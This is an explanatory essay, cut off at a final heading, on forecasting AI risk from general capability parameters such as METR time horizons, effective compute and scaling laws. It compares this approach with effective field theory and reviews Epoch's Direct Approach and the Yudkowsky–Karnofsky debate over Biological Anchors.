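# Forecasting AI risk from general capability parameters, without a model of the architecture

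## What it means to forecast risk without knowing how the system is built

A forecast of AI risk is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some serious harm, and by when. The harm might be a large cyberattack, a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help, or a loss of human control over AI systems. For most technologies, forecasters start from the design. To estimate a reactor's failure rate, for example, an engineer lists the parts that can break and works out what follows when they do. Some forecasters of AI risk instead describe a future system by a few general quantities, such as the length of task it can complete or the amount of computation behind it, without modeling how it is built. They give a range of plausible values to whatever they do not know.

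They do this because the systems that may matter most do not exist yet. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay on why AI safety is hard to study, notes that researchers therefore cannot experiment on them directly. Waiting for evidence is also unattractive because, according to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), even the less direct kinds typically require someone to build powerful AI, which increases the risk under study, if that risk is real.

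The design of these systems is also uncertain. "Architecture" here means the type of network, the training method and the way the system reasons at run time. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call the architecture of a possible human-level system "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". They are less sure about systems beyond human level, and they list a shift to a new paradigm as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, which they picture as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The design is therefore most uncertain for the most powerful systems, which are also the ones that worry people most.

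Knowing the full design of an AI model would tell a forecaster less about its risks than knowing the design of a reactor does. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes current models as the product of optimisation in billions or trillions of dimensions, with no set of parts that humans designed and can interpret one by one. Even a developer who knows every line of the training code has to test the finished model to find out what it can do. A forecaster who ignores the architecture therefore loses some information, but nobody could have calculated the risk from the architecture anyway.

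### The four parts of a forecast

These forecasts differ greatly in detail but share four parts: a capability parameter, a rule for how it grows, a threshold, and an inference from crossing the threshold to harm. A forecaster can know a lot about one part and still be guessing about another.

A capability parameter is a number that represents how much a system can do without describing how it does it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), a mathematical study of AI that speeds up AI research, calls this parameter A. Choosing what A should measure is hard because there is no agreed measure of intelligence. Modellers often use it for computational efficiency, which determines how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. This makes the mathematics tractable, but Forethought points out that such a model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, with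 each AI worker staying as intelligent as before.

The growth rule is an equation for how fast the parameter rises. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered an early version in 2014. As *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) describes his formulas, they relate progress to the effort that goes into improving a system's intelligence and to "recalcitrance", the resistance that the problem puts up. A common form in recent work is

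dA/dt = k · Aʳ

The rate at which capability rises equals a constant k times the current capability raised to the power r. Both k and r are coefficients, unknown numbers that set how strongly one quantity affects another. If r is 0, capability grows by the same amount every year. If r is 1, it grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives an infinite value at a finite date. Probably no one in the field takes the infinity literally. Forethought suggests reading it as physicists often read infinities in their models, as a sign that something outside the equation must take over before that date.

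The form of the equation is also a guess. Forethought's study replaces Aʳ with A·log A and gets growth that overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity. No value of r can produce this growth, so a forecaster who considers only powers of A inadvertently rules it out, however wide a range they allow for r.

A threshold is the capability level at which a forecaster assumes that a given harm becomes possible. Nobody has observed the threshold for the gravest harms, so forecasters have to define it, and the definition can move a result by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour,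 which also requires firms to deploy the machines, was 2116. Changing the wording of a single definition shifted the answers by ten to fifteen years.

Developers who want a warning can set a trigger below the threshold, at an easier capability that they expect to come first. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that the dangerous capability could appear without the expected precursor, in which case there would be no warning period.

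How much a misplaced threshold matters depends on how capability grows. Suppose a forecaster puts the dangerous level at 1,000 times today's capability when it is actually 10,000 times.

- With growth by a fixed amount each year (r = 0), the true date is ten times as far away as the forecast date.
- With exponential growth (r = 1), a thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings and the extra factor of ten only 3.3 more, so the wait is a third longer.
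- With r = 2, the wait is longer by less than a tenth of one percent, because almost all the growth comes just before the equation's infinite point.

The exact point where danger begins is thus worth debating if growth is slow, but it hardly affects the predicted date if growth is explosive and the equation still holds at such high capability levels.

After a system crosses a capability threshold, harm still requires someone to misuse the capability, or the system to act on it, and then defences to fail. *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats the size and structure of the harm after a critical barrier falls separately from how such events begin. It borrows a simple model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which adverse events arrive at random at some average rate and each one brings a loss of random size. One event a year with an average loss of 1 and one event a century with an average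 loss of 100 have the same expected loss per year, but they call for very different preparations, and an insurer would learn little about the rarer kind from a few years without an event.

Many well-known forecasts estimate when human-level AI will arrive but not the risk it would pose. Estimating the date requires only a parameter, a growth rule and a threshold. To estimate the risk, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely harm would be if human-level AI arrived and how large that harm would be, and a growth curve contains no information about either.

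### How much each parameter assumes about design

Capability parameters are not equally free of assumptions about architecture. The most demanding in common use is the scaling law of a single model family. This is a fitted curve that relates a model's error on a test to the resources that went into training it. A typical one has the form

error = E + a / Cᵇ

where C is the training computation, E is a floor that more computation cannot remove, and a and b set how quickly the error falls towards it. All three numbers belong to one kind of network and one training recipe, and researchers who change either have to fit the curve again. In return the curve is precise. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, though they also cite cases in which simple ones break down.

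Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches an old test score with a third of the computation, the forecaster treats it as if the hardware had tripled. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly factors, 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. A forecaster can use this number without specifying the network that future developers will train, but must still assume that better algorithms and more hardware can substitute for each other at some rate. That assumption is reasonable for the many small refinements to which the report attributes most past gains, but such a rate has no clear meaning for an invention that can do what older methods could not do with any amount of computation.

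The estimate also becomes less reliable over long periods. Genewein and colleagues cite figures for the algorithmic factor from about 3 to about 6 a year. Replacing 3 with 6 for a decade multiplies the final amount of effective compute by 2¹⁰, or roughly a thousand. The forecaster still has to convert effective compute into capability. If each equal gain in capability requires ten times as much effective compute, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential too. The report leaves open which of these relationships holds, or whether the true one lies between them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* notes that some safety frameworks use "effective compute" for any activity that makes models more capable. This avoids the conversion, but effective compute then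 can't be used to predict capability because the two terms mean the same thing.

Measures of output leave out the inputs. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research organisation Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. Either would apply to a machine built on principles nobody has thought of yet, provided it could take the tests. Sarma and colleagues similarly define artificial general intelligence by whether a system can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. But a trend in such a measure depends more on how systems are built than the measure itself does, because it reflects all the inventions of the years it covers. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that new inventions will keep coming at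 a similar rate and have effects of a similar size.

Forecasting from the base rates of other technologies requires the fewest assumptions. A forecaster might ask how often earlier inventions led to catastrophe, or how often a fast technical trend continued for another decade. This requires no knowledge of how AI systems work and very little knowledge of AI. The difficulty is that past cases may not be relevant to AI. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no past event bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, so forecasters have no basis for induction. That may be too strong, since past technologies offer some evidence on how quickly inventions spread and how well institutions respond. Still, a base rate that would be the same whatever AI turned out to be provides little information about AI in particular.

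### Coefficients, priors and cutoffs in physics

Physicists routinely make predictions without modeling the underlying mechanism. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist Dan Roberts uses the example of a gas. A room holds some 10²⁵ molecules, and nobody tracks them, because simple laws of pressure and temperature emerge from their large number. Effective field theory applies the same idea more systematically. It describes what physicists observe at one scale and uses a few coefficients to represent the effects of everything unknown at smaller scales.

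A classic case is Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak interaction, the force behind one kind of radioactive decay. In the theory, four particles interact at a single point, and one measured number gives the strength of the interaction. The theory doesn't describe what happens inside that point. Koberinski notes in *The breakdown of effective field theory in particle physics* that its equations fail at energies of around 100 GeV (a unit physicists use for both energy and mass). The W and Z particles, which carry the force, have masses of roughly 80 and 90 GeV. Physicists could use the theory without knowing the mechanism, and they could also calculate roughly the energy at which they would start to need it.

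Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory*, write the general form for an observable quantity X as

X = X₀ · Σ cₙQⁿ = X₀ · (c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + …)

X₀ is a reference value, the natural size of the quantity, and the cₙ are coefficients. Q is the energy under study (strictly, the momentum) divided by the cutoff energy, at which physics the theory leaves out begins to matter. When Q is below 1, each power of Q is smaller than the one before, so a physicist can measure the first few coefficients and drop the rest of the terms.

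The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. Suppose the physicist keeps the terms up to n = 2, and suppose that no coefficient is larger than some number c̄. The neglected terms then add up to at most

c̄ · (Q³ + Q⁴ + Q⁵ + …) = c̄ · Q³ / (1 − Q)

| Q (energy ÷ cutoff energy) | Largest coefficient, c̄ | Neglected terms, at most, as a share of X₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39% |
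| 0.9 | 1 | 729% |

Coefficients ten times larger make the worst-case error ten times larger, but raising Q from 0.3 to 0.9 makes it about 190 times larger. A physicist would then have to keep every term up to n = 52 to bring the error back under 4%. The energies need not be far apart. For the scattering of neutrons off protons, Furnstahl and colleagues cite a cutoff of about 600 MeV, which puts Q = 0.3 at 180 MeV and Q = 0.9 at 540 MeV.

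The middle column of the table contains a judgement about numbers that nobody has measured. Statisticians call this a prior, which is the probability distribution a forecaster assigns to an unknown number before the data determine it. *Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory* (2017) gives the simplest version. If a physicist knows only that the coefficients have an upper limit on their size, the prior that assumes the least spreads probability evenly over every value within the limit and assigns none outside it.

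Furnstahl and colleagues tried several priors, including a bell curve, and got consistent 68% intervals for the error. That agreement depends on having data, since with little data the prior largely determines the estimate. *Nucleon Polarisabilities at and Beyond Physical Pion Masses* (2015) reports that the choice of prior changes the estimated error by 10–15% once physicists know three orders of the series, and by more when they know fewer.

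In the broad sense, a cutoff is any bound the modeller sets. The cutoff energy bounds the region where the theory can be trusted, and c̄ bounds the values the prior allows. Growth forecasts often include another cutoff, a ceiling on how far growth can go.

This approach works under four conditions. The scales have to be separate, so that events at very small distances affect larger scales only through the coefficients. Known symmetries have to limit the possible terms, so that a physicist can list all the permitted ones without knowing the deeper theory. The coefficients have to be close to 1, an expectation that physicists call naturalness and that has failed in some important cases. Finally, the physicist has to stay well below the cutoff.

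Physicists can also check the cutoff itself. Furnstahl and colleagues point out that a wrong choice leads to coefficients of unnatural size. If the real cutoff is half the assumed energy, for example, the fitted coefficients tend to double from each term to the next, so a physicist who has fitted several terms can see that something is wrong.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

No published forecast of AI risk appears to use this apparatus, so the comparison here is original. It is meant to aid explanation and has no record of successful predictions.

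The closest published work has a different purpose. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose applying renormalisation, the set of techniques physicists use to move a theory from one scale to another, to the insides of neural networks. They hope for guarantees about how much the omitted fine detail can matter, and they do not claim that networks meet the strict conditions of field theory. *Renormalization Redux*, a post in the same line of research, asks what the natural cutoff of an AI system would be but does not claim to know.

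Roberts applies physics to AI risk only to show that computation cannot grow without limit, since about 10³⁷ AI chips in one place would collapse into a black hole. By his figures, GPT-4 needed on the order of 10⁴ chips, 33 orders of magnitude below that limit. He concedes that the limit probably makes no practical difference to anyone who thinks of AI as a technology, even a transformative one. He says the argument is aimed at people who imagine a machine with infinite power.

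Of the conditions that hold in physics, AI forecasting comes closest to meeting the separation of scales. Many small algorithmic improvements add up to a fairly steady trend, somewhat as many molecular collisions add up to a steady pressure. But a single new method might shift the whole trend, and nothing comparable happens among the molecules in a gas.

AI forecasting has no equivalent of symmetry in physics. No principle permits Aʳ and forbids A·log A, so a forecaster cannot list every possible growth rule and then use data to choose among them. The physicist's notion of an ordinary size is just as hard to transfer. A physicist expects coefficients near 1 because X₀ and Q already account for the units and scales. For the exponent r, 0.9 and 1.1 are both ordinary values, but 0.9 gives growth slower than exponential, while 1.1 gives growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

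The cutoff raises the most serious difficulty. A physicist can usually choose to work at low Q and decline questions about energies beyond the theory's range. Forecasters of AI risk have much less choice, because they are asking about thresholds that no system has yet crossed, often far above the capabilities they have data for. They also have no equivalent of the physicist's measured coefficients, whose growth would show that the cutoff was in the wrong place. Even when past data fit the growth rule well, forecasters can't tell from them whether they are working at the equivalent of Q = 0.3 or Q = 0.9.

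## The case for forecasting from general parameters

METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models), Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project (the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*) all forecast well beyond the systems they have data on. The strongest version of their case starts from the claim that harm depends on what a system can do. A program that can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a hospital's software endangers the hospital whether the program runs on today's neural networks or on a design nobody has invented yet. The hospital needs to know roughly when such a program will exist. The design matters more to someone building a defence, or when the harm also depends on what the system tends to do.

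This is why measures of output appeal to forecasters. The AI Futures Project calls METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes this in *Against the METR graph*, but he thinks the time horizon shows very little.

The case also relies on aggregation. Suppose developers make 100 improvements in a year, each adding 1 unit of capability on average, on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Any single improvement could easily add nothing or twice the average. But if the improvements are independent, the spread of their sum grows only with the square root of their number, so the year's total is about 100 units, give or take 10. A forecaster can therefore predict the total to within about 10% without being able to predict any single improvement.

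Aggregation works much less well if the improvements are not independent. If each pair has a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because all the improvements depend on the same budgets, the spread rises from 10 units to 33. Aggregation also fails if one improvement makes up much of the total. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, suggests that this may have happened in 2024, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 appeared and time horizons began to double about twice as fast.

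Finally, decisions can't wait until the design is known. In two years, time horizons grow 13-fold at the slowest rate METR has published and about 300-fold at the fastest. A government that starts drafting a law only after it has seen the dangerous system will probably be too late. The explainer therefore advises policymakers to watch how fast time horizons are growing more than how long they are now.

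### Epoch's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses a scaling law to estimate a date for transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) sets out the method, and an interactive model from Epoch AI adds projections over time.

The starting point is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to more than 400 language models in 2022:

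L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of adjustable weights in the network and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap L − E therefore measures how far the model's text differs from human text.

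The next step makes that gap easier to interpret. Imagine a judge who reads a text token by token and has to decide whether the model or a human expert wrote it. On average, each token gives an ideal judge L − E units of evidence. A judge who starts from even odds and stops at 90% confidence has to read about

k = 1.8 · s / (L − E)

tokens. Here s is the "slowdown", the factor by which a human judge needs more text than an ideal one. With a gap of 0.01 and a slowdown of 50, k is about 9,000 tokens. Epoch puts the average scientific paper at 5,600 tokens, so the judge would typically finish a paper without being sure who wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model whose work is this hard to tell from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert.

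Epoch then calculates how much training computation would produce the required k. Using its central values for the scaling law (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the gap shrinks in proportion to C⁻⁰·¹⁵, where C is the computation, if that computation is divided optimally between network size and data. Making k ten times larger therefore takes about three million times as much computation.

This makes the result extremely sensitive to the slowdown and the required k, and Epoch had to poll its own staff for both. The poll put the slowdown between about 10 and 290 (the 15th and 85th percentiles) and the required k between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (an 80% interval). Across that slowdown range, the required computation changes by a factor of more than a billion. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tried different settings in the interactive model and also found it fairly sensitive to both numbers.

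The last step compares this requirement with the effective compute available each year. Epoch calculates effective compute by multiplying spending on the largest training run by computation per dollar and by algorithmic efficiency. It caps spending, gains from specialised chips and algorithmic progress. It then runs the model many times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs each time. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. Epoch's default settings give 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Convergence Analysis reported a median of 2033 for the same model, and Epoch has revised the inputs several times.

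The method, which Barnett and Besiroglu call "task-agnostic", still assumes a kind of architecture because its scaling law describes autoregressive models. These models produce text one token at a time and base each token on the ones before it. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the fitted law strictly applies only to the model and dataset that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Epoch counts later changes in architecture as gains in algorithmic efficiency.

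*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* defends its method as a way to calculate an upper bound on how hard it is to train a model that can think reliably over long sequences. It makes no claim about how developers will train transformative models. If someone finds a better design, transformative AI arrives sooner and the bound still holds.

Treating the computation estimate as an upper bound answers the objection that copying human text is an inefficient route to competence. But an upper bound is less useful for forecasting risk, because it gives only a latest date, and a forecaster usually wants to know how early a danger could arrive. To get a central estimate, Epoch uses judgement to lower the requirement. It multiplies the distance from 10²⁵ operations, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, which turns a requirement of 10³² into 10³⁰.

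The method's main attraction is that researchers could test it. Barnett and Besiroglu say this is hard to do with forecasts based on biology, such as the Biological Anchors report. They propose measuring the slowdown with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and signal when they are 90% sure who wrote it. They also suggest applying the method to chess and Go and comparing its estimates with the computation those games actually required.

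### Forecasting from inputs instead of present abilities

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), published in Epoch's newsletter, Erdil gives a more general argument for starting from inputs. He accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI systems can already do with some competence. But he thinks it works badly for tasks they can't yet do at all, and he expects most future economic gains to come from those tasks.

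One of Erdil's examples is the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation. Another is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows. Language models could affect 20% of tasks, and automation would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting the cost of these tasks by 15% raises productivity on them by 17.6%, which comes to about 0.8% for the whole economy. Erdil finds this reasonable for a better version of the language models of the time, but not for whatever AI exists ten years later. Someone who counted only the harms that today's systems can cause would make the same mistake about risk.

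Erdil starts instead from the human brain, a physical system that already does these tasks with limited resources. He estimates that it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and 10²⁴ in the first thirty years of life. Developers can already supply that much computation, and they have enough training data for most tasks, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations.

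He then spreads probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over the computation that developers might need to find such an algorithm. This ranges from what they have already used, somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, up to 10⁴⁵. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a 16–20% chance of success. Erdil halves the 20% to 10% in case the model is wrong. He adds that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

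This requires much less knowledge of architecture than a scaling law does, although Erdil still has some kind of neural network in mind. But the answer depends heavily on the upper end of the range. Ending the range at 10⁴⁰ instead of 10⁴⁵ would raise the answer from 20% to 30%.

Erdil's argument also counts against some other forecasts from general parameters. He advises against using present abilities, or even their present rate of change, to forecast more than a few years ahead, and METR's best-known result is a rate of change.

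### METR's doubling times

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the time horizon. Skilled professionals first attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. AI models then attempt each task several times. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each model's results, which is equivalent to

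p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

METR then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a trend. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, because it saw no sign of a slowdown. When the data cover only the rising part of such a curve, small changes in the measurements greatly change the estimated ceiling.

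In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

With the older tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so the update alone shortened it by almost a fifth. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed older ones less. The doubling times in the January table are therefore probably a little too short.

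METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article gives the doubling time in the earlier plot as four months, close to the 131-day estimate.

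The slope is more reliable than the individual horizons. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles, and the line moves up without getting steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different treatments of the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not rule out that METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the slope too.

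### Working out when AI reaches a threshold

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI could run a serious cyberattack without skilled help once it can complete software tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart on 8 May 2026, had a horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The wait is

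wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. A more cautious attacker might need a system that can handle a working year, or 2,000 hours, which takes 7 doublings. Counting from 8 May 2026, the results are:

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 300 days (March 2027) | 620 days (January 2028) |
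| 131 days | 440 days (July 2027) | 910 days (November 2028) |
| 196 days | 660 days (February 2028) | 1,370 days (February 2030) |

The threshold and the growth rate affect the length of the wait about equally. Choosing a threshold of a year instead of a month roughly doubles the wait at any of the three rates, and choosing the slowest rate instead of the fastest multiplies it by 2.2 at either threshold. But the two thresholds differ by a factor of 12, while the three rates are all estimates from the same chart. A forecaster can therefore be vague about the threshold and still get a useful date, but has to decide whether the fast growth since 2024 will last.

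The long-run rate has already led to one forecast that looked too slow. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The starting point is also uncertain. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, none of which was longer than 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month. If the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was really 8 hours, every wait in the table is longer by one doubling time, or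 about three to six and a half months.

### What the forecasters themselves warn about

In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) stands by the long-run slope but calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All of its tasks were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. It isn't clear whether an AI with a one-month horizon could do a month of someone's job alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager. A 50% success rate is also too low for much real work. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

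Results from actual research work suggest that this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research is therefore probably nearer two hours than sixteen, although these success rates have risen quickly since March. METR's November update also tested judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but warns that these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models more easily because computers can check the answers.

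Forecasters also disagree about whether the rate will hold. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January estimates, expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. The AI Futures Project's model allows growth to become faster than exponential. METR points out that the coefficient for how much faster can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Little data is available to estimate that coefficient. Some of the most relevant evidence concerns how much AI already speeds up AI research, and much of it is secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

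Epoch is similarly cautious about the Direct Approach. It calls its values for the main parameters "illustrative and highly speculative guesses". It also says the resulting dates show what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, which may differ from what its researchers believe given everything else they know.

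## The case that the mechanism has to be known

Epoch AI, METR and Erdil each pick a quantity they can measure or estimate and forecast when it will reach a certain level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could wipe out humanity, objects in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the quantity a forecaster can measure may not be the one that decides the outcome. He accepts that human-level AI will probably come, but he doubts anyone can say when without knowing how developers will build it.

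His essay consists of imaginary conversations with forecasters, starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. He concluded that human-level AI would arrive around then. Japan's Earth Simulator was already running at about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations a second in 2002, but human-level AI did not arrive around 2010.

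Yudkowsky explains the failure with three factors. In symbols, which he doesn't use himself, human-level AI becomes possible in the first year t when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

C is the computing power available, K is what researchers know about building AI, and R is the computing power that someone with that knowledge would need to build it. Moravec could graph C, but nobody could graph K or R, and he had effectively assumed that R would equal the computing power of one brain. R falls as researchers learn more, so C and R should eventually meet, but a graph of C alone can't show when.

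An error about R, like a misplaced threshold, matters less when growth is fast. A new method that cut the requirement by a factor of 1,000 would bring the date forward by ten years at the growth Moravec expected (about a thousandfold per decade), but by only three years at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

Fast growth won't bring AI to human level if the existing method stops improving before then. R is then infinite until someone finds a better method, and the forecaster needs to know when that will happen. This is the strongest part of Yudkowsky's argument, because no range of growth rates accounts for this possibility.

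Under a joke law of risk that Yudkowsky also proposed, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum. An error of 20 points in that estimate would move the predicted date by 30 years. People would still know that the danger was growing, and they could act on that.

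### Can a forecaster treat a new method as faster progress?

The essay's main target is Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. It used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need, and its median date was about 2050. It allowed for new methods by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation required for a given task every two to three years. Epoch's Direct Approach treats changes in architecture similarly.

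Yudkowsky calculates that this assumption implies algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 when given 50 times the computing power. He thinks this is absurd. In 2006, researchers could barely train neural networks more than a few layers deep, and making the networks wider didn't help much. The 2007 winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. Its makers had no standard way to use more computing power to build one much better model.

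If he is right, no efficiency factor can describe the discovery of how to train deep networks, because the discovery let developers use computation that would previously have been wasted. A forecaster in 2006 who measured the rate of small refinements would have had no reason to expect it.

But Yudkowsky did not run the experiment. In his dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy insists that its model fits the past well, but in place of its explanation he writes only that he can't predict it. A comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also gives a good reason to pay special attention to computing power. Over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human research effort has grown by only a few. If progress depends on both, computing power is the factor that has changed more, and it is also easier to measure.

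### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, replied that most of the critique attacks assumptions the report doesn't make. Cotra had discussed the possibility that transformative AI would come from a completely different paradigm. She argued that by the time developers could afford the expensive route she described, someone would probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. Karnofsky therefore reads the estimate as a "soft upper bound" on how long transformative AI will take, much like the bound in Epoch's Direct Approach.

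Karnofsky also answers Yudkowsky's comparison with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to appear as soon as computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thinks they will use computation just as differently. Karnofsky says he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily with the power it used, if that power was now approaching the brain's, and if no better measure was available, but he thinks computation is a better measure. These conditions are a sensible test for any capability parameter, though a parameter could meet them for every past method and still fail for the next one.

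Karnofsky is right that the report did not depend on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) remaining the best method. His reply is weaker on whether the expensive route would work at all, which it must if the forecast is to give an upper bound. Yudkowsky called that assumption "probably false" and guessed that a scaled-up GPT model would level off at around the ability of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from the GPT design would be a strong contender, given enough computing power and a few more decades of innovation. Both are judgements about architecture. The forecast still assumes that at least one design would eventually succeed, even though it doesn't need to predict which will come first.

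Later models are far more capable than GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky. But they don't cleanly test Yudkowsky's guess, which was about the exact GPT design with the training techniques of 2021, because developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning.

Cotra also treated the report's numbers as a rough central estimate as well as a bound. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra did so after weighing reasons why the numbers might be too late against reasons why they might be too early. How far to adjust them depends on how likely someone is to find a method that needs less compute, and how soon, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the central estimate.

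The outcome gives some support to both men. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the assumptions that critics disputed have held up, but a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. An earlier arrival would be consistent with that date as an upper bound, but people who used it as a central estimate for planning would have had too little time.

Karnofsky judges forecasts more leniently than Yudkowsky does. He thinks Moravec, who would have said 2010 to 2020 after allowing for errors, looks impressive compared with the common view in 1988 that AI was nowhere in sight. That standard is fair for persuading people that the subject deserves attention, but it is less help to a government deciding which year a safety law must be in force. Yudkowsky advises people without special knowledge to adopt policies that would work with two years' warning or less.

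### Ruthenis on evidence from current systems

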